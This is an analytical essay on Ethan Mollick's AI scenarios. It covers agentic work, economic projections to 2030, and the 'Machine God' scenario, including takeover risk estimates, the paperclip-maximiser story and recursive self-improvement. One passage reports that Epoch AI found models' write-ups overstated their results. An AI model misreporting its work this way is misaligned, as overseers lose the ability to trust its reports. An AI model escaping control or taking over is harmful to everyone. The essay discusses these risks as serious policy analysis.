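On page 90 Mollick calls perfect AI companions "a true near-term possibility". He expects companies to start building chatbots to maximise engagement, as they already do with social media feeds. He also expects more people to believe, by choice or bad luck, that their companions are real.

People could become less lonely and more isolated at the same time, because someone who talks to an AI companion every evening may feel better and see fewer people. Measuring only loneliness would test only half of the prediction. Even a large rise in AI companionship would not show that we are in the third scenario, because Mollick predicts that chatbots will become much more compelling even if the technology stops advancing (p. 198).

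### The end of co-intelligence

In June 2026 Mollick announced the end of co-intelligence, the way of working that his first book was named after. It meant working back and forth with a chatbot while adding one's own knowledge and scepticism. In a podcast interview, Sana's *Ethan Mollick*, he explained that people had to work this way because chatbots made many mistakes and couldn't act in the world. By 2026 models made fewer errors and could do several hours of work alone. Mollick dates the change to late 2025, when the first real coding agents appeared, and argues that chatbots were never the AI companies' long-term aim. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

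The first book described two models for working with AI. "Centaurs" divide tasks between themselves and the AI, while "cyborgs" blend their work with it. In October Mollick added the "conjurer", who summons agents, assigns them work and evaluates the results. He made the charts for his retrospective this way, offering a few sentences of suggestions and repeatedly asking the AI to "make it better". The AI also corrected his arithmetic when he was about to call the post "28 months on the exponential".

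The most radical example is a three-person team at StrongDM, a security software company. Its rules forbid humans from writing or reviewing code. Some AI agents write the software and others test it in simulated customer environments, until humans approve the finished product. Each engineer is expected to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI. The team is close to the new kind of enterprise Mollick imagined. However, he told Sana that taking people out entirely is probably the wrong approach, because an organisation needs judgement other than the AI's.

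Mollick's claim that co-intelligence has ended applies only to the most advanced way of using AI. Many people still work by exchanging messages with a chatbot, and in March he had observed that remarkably little had changed in most organisations. He doesn't think people have become unnecessary, and he wrote every chapter draft of *Co-Existence* himself, partly because AI is still a poor long-form writer.

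The change weakens one of his four rules from 2024, "be the human in the loop". He now says that "you can only be in so many loops at once", and conjurers risk losing control over how the AI gets its results. A paper he describes in his first book (pages 128–129) gives a reason to take this risk seriously. In it, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless, which he called "falling asleep at the wheel". A conjurer's main job is to check the work, and better agents make that job both more important and harder to do well.

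### Measurable thresholds for 2030

The Anthropic Institute's three paths to 2030 illustrate Mollick's scenario with dates and units. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the share of tasks that AI could affect by the share of those tasks for which people use it. The result is the share of all tasks done with AI, which the paper estimates was 14% times 10%, or 1.4%, in mid-2026. The table gives the values for the start of 2030.

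| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of national income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Office and professional jobs, change since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |

To grow from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, the share must double about every nine and a half months. The substantial path requires a doubling every 13 or 14 months, and the modest path requires one every 28 months. These are rates of diffusion, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

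The extreme path comes closest to a world that needs much less human labour, but Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely it is. Even on this path, shorter working weeks and a basic income would not follow automatically. GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but workers' total income is only 0.5% higher, because nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Many office workers lose their jobs instead of working fewer hours. A government would have to redistribute much of the gain to produce the leisure Mollick describes.

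It is too early to tell which path the economy is on. AI has had little measurable effect on the labour market as a whole, but that would be true early on any of the three paths, since almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. The model leaves out advances in robotics, political conflict and catastrophic risks, so it can provide thresholds for the economic part of "Exponential Growth" but not for AI-tocracy or a wave of hacking.

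## "The Machine God": AI surpasses humans

"In the fourth scenario, human supremacy ends," Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* (p. 207, quoted in *Notebook for Co-Intelligence*). He explains how this could happen in Chapter 2. According to notes on the book, one or more AGIs might work around the clock to make themselves more intelligent until they invent a superintelligence, at which point humans become obsolete. Mollick also retells the story of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. It kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies and never considers whether people are worth saving, because they are not paper clips.

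"Supremacy" could mean being the most able or being in charge. Computers surpassed the best human chess players in the 1990s, but people still decide when to switch the computers off. Some accounts of the scenario, including the webinar report by Knowledge at Wharton, combine supremacy with sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain.

### Ability, sentience and control

An AI could be better than people at almost everything without being sentient or out of control. A chess program on a phone can beat any grandmaster, but nobody thinks it has feelings, and its user can close it at any time. An AI with the same lead in law, medicine and physics might also have no feelings and be easy to shut down.

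Sentience doesn't require great ability. A mouse can feel pain although it can't do arithmetic, and a simple AI might in principle have experiences too. The reader's notes *Living and working with AI* record that Mollick's book mentions 14 signs of sentience from AI researchers, who would have little need for such a list if test scores were enough to tell whether an AI is sentient.

Software can also escape control without being clever or sentient. A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, can spread faster than its author can stop it.

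An AI's ability still affects how well people can control it. People eventually clean up after a computer worm because they can outthink it, but they might not be able to do the same with an AI that can outthink them. Whether an AI is sentient matters a great deal for how people should treat it, but much less for how dangerous it is.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, leaves sentience out of his definition of an AI takeover. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, which Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*, he described AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now. He said anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

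### Is the danger improbable?

Mollick argues that people should concentrate on the middle scenarios and on what he calls "the many small catastrophes that AI can bring" (p. 209) rather than on a takeover. His reasons are that a takeover is improbable, or at least that nobody can say how probable it is, and that dwelling on it makes people passive.

In 2024 Mollick said an existential threat was unlikely, but by May 2026 he was telling executives that "nobody knows anything". If that is true, nobody can confidently call the danger small. Others have put numbers on the risk, and some are high.

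Christiano said in Toronto that there is a high risk of a takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He put the risk over the next twelve months at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of extinction risk above 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). He considered current models low-risk, so his worry is about their successors.

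The table compares these figures with the experts' estimate in Mollick's book. If a risk p is spread evenly over n years, the annual risk is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in *Co-Intelligence* | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | To 2100 | 12% | 0.2% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | A decade | Above 10% | Above 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10% | About 10% |
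| Christiano, at full speed | AI takeover | Three years | About 50% | About 21% |

The annual risks differ by a factor of about 100, partly because they are for different events. A takeover need not kill anyone, although Christiano thinks many deaths are reasonably likely. Timing also contributes to the gap, since the experts gave their estimate before Mollick's book came out in 2024, whereas Christiano said that the last three to six months had been extremely alarming.

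All these figures are judgements, and Christiano presented his as rough, saying the risk looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". People who expect disaster are more likely to make a career of preventing it, so Christiano and Hubinger may be more worried than a typical expert.

But doubt about the exact figure isn't enough to support Mollick's argument. A 12% chance of losing a tenth of humanity works out to almost 100 million deaths on average. Even a 1% chance works out to about 8 million, which is far too many to ignore.

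### Does fear make people passive?

Mollick writes that a focus on apocalypse "robs most of us of agency and responsibility" (p. 32). People come to see AI as something that a handful of companies choose whether to build, and that only a few dozen executives and top officials have a say in.

The people giving the warnings in late 2026 also proposed responses. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, he explained how theft could add to the risk of an AI takeover. If China stole the technology partway through an intelligence explosion, American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models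 going wrong.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also treated the danger as something people can act on. On 30 November they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

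They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit that companies can game may offer little protection, but the exchange was about how to control the danger, and nobody in it treated disaster as inevitable.

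These are all insiders, however, which partly supports Mollick. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but that still leaves the decision to two companies. He also hopes governments will intervene, and voters can influence governments. Mollick makes a similar point elsewhere in Chapter 2. According to the longer notes, he wants the public to learn about AI so that it can press for an "aligned" future, in which AI shares human values. A warning that gives people nothing to do may well make them passive, which is a reason to add a proposal to it.

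### Small catastrophes and large ones

Mollick's small catastrophes include job losses in developing countries, which may hurt the people least able to cope. He also hopes for "local eucatastrophes", sudden turns for the better, such as tedious work becoming rewarding or struggling students finding a way forward (p. 209).

In the 2024 webinar, Mollick recommended "fast regulations", in which regulators watch closely and act as harms appear. This suits phone scams, because society survives the first cases and can learn from them, but it would not suit a takeover, after which regulators would have no power to act. Even someone who accepts everything Mollick says about small catastrophes therefore needs a separate policy for a takeover, prepared in advance.

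Mollick is more persuasive about where his readers should put their effort. A head teacher can decide how a school uses AI this year but has almost no influence over whether anyone builds a superintelligence. That is a good reason for a practical handbook to spend little time on the fourth scenario, though a weaker one for society to do the same, since different people can work on different problems.

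Mollick made his latest case in his Axios interview with Mills, a week before Christiano's first lecture. He said that if the panic is about AI killing everyone, people won't be able to talk about anything else. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. He also said the technology now damaging schools could become a universal tutor.

This argument no longer depends on the apocalypse being unlikely. In *The Overhang* (2026), a post from September, Mollick had already written that he didn't think the people worried about AI risk were wrong. He objected to focusing only on future AI when current models can transform large parts of the economy.

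Mollick's case now depends mainly on whether fear of extinction distracts people from other worries about AI. It may, because journalists and legislators have limited time. But that fear could also make voters more willing to regulate AI in general, including its effects on jobs and schools, and Mollick gives no evidence that distraction is the larger effect.

### From mathematics to poetry

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model therefore made headway on roughly 9% of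 them. That rate is more impressive than it would be on an exam, because a research problem can occupy a mathematician for years.

In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, which studies shapes under stretching and bending. GeekRadar described the result in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). According to the conjecture, any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but never smoothly. The main result's proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

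Specialists had not expected such rapid progress. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), Mollick writes that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A few weeks earlier, betting markets had predicted a proof in 2035, and one leading mathematician had thought it would not come before 2050. Forecasts about one field don't show when AI will surpass people in general, but errors this large are a reason to doubt confident claims that this is decades away.

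Progress in writing has been much less impressive. In June Mollick complained that AI has difficulty telling good stories, and that its prose has obvious verbal habits and is dull to read at length. One likely reason for the difference is that a computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a chapter is interesting.

He found similar weaknesses in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which he tested for *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The research would have taken people months, and Mollick found no major errors in it, but the first version of the course was fifteen joyless weeks long, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The AI also confidently explained the rhythm of poems while ignoring what Auden had written about them. Mollick had to point out each problem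 himself, after which the AI fixed it in minutes.

The same model did much better at hacking a small USB keyboard. Without public instructions, it worked out how to control the lights and joystick and wrote six games for it on the first attempt.

### Is it AGI yet?

Mollick's verdict in that post, dated 9 November, was "almost". He defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, so it is less demanding than the one in the longer notes, where AGI is as capable and flexible as a human.

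Mollick calls the current state "Jagged AGI". He had already used the term in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which were far weaker models. Because it fits both generations, the term gives little indication of how far AI still has to go. His description of the gaps is more informative. He says they used to be simple errors and invented facts, and are now mostly failures of taste and judgement.

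He also asked Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan. But he stopped before launch, partly because he feared that customers would pay for a poor product, so the experiment did not test whether AI can run a business.

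None of these weaknesses rules out a takeover. An AI would not need to write a good novel or explain Auden to seize control, though it would probably need to be good at hacking, planning and persuasion. Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans little chance of competing with it. He also thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. So AI could become uncontrollable before it meets Mollick's definition of AGI, or it could meet the definition and stay under control.

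### AI that improves AI

Automated AI research is the most plausible link between "Exponential Growth" and "The Machine God". If AI does the research that improves AI, each doubling in capability could make the next one come faster.

Suppose AI's capability doubles in four months and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 26 months instead of 40, and 20 take 35 months instead of 80. Any number of doublings would fit within 40 months, which is impossible in practice because experiments take time and chips are limited. The important question is whether those limits apply before or after AI passes human ability.

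In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

An October test by Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), had less impressive results. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method.

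Both results can be right. Much of a company's research is running experiments and fixing code, which an AI can lead without having an important new idea, whereas Epoch AI tested for such ideas. Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. That is a reason to be wary of Anthropic's figure, which is based on ratings supplied by models.

Even if the 26% is accurate, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast if AI did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, a larger speedup than 26% would produce directly, which suggests that AI also speeds up work that people lead or that something else is contributing.

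This makes the transition hard to predict. Most of the acceleration happens when AI takes over the last few tasks that still need people, and inventing new methods may be one of them. Progress could look like Mollick's third scenario until shortly before it becomes the fourth.

### A book for the years before AGI

The website for Mollick's *Co-Existence* (2026) describes the book as "written in, and about, a time before true AGI". The book is a guide to working with AI that is better than people at some things and worse at others. The site's examples of what AI still does badly are counting objects in a picture, staying consistent through a long conversation and knowing when to say "I don't know".

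Limiting the book to this period lets Mollick give practical advice without predicting what happens next, but nobody knows how long the period will last. He gave his verdict of "almost" less than three weeks after publication. Christiano told Patel that, if nothing slows development, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year.

In the book, Mollick names four human advantages he expects to stay useful as AI improves: deep knowledge, wide knowledge, taste and agency. His own experiments support this for now. He used taste to judge that the Auden course was dull, and knowledge of Auden would help anyone spot a careless reading of a poem. But an AI that knew more and had better taste would need less of that help. Agency could remain useful for longer, because someone must still decide what AI should do, if people remain in control.
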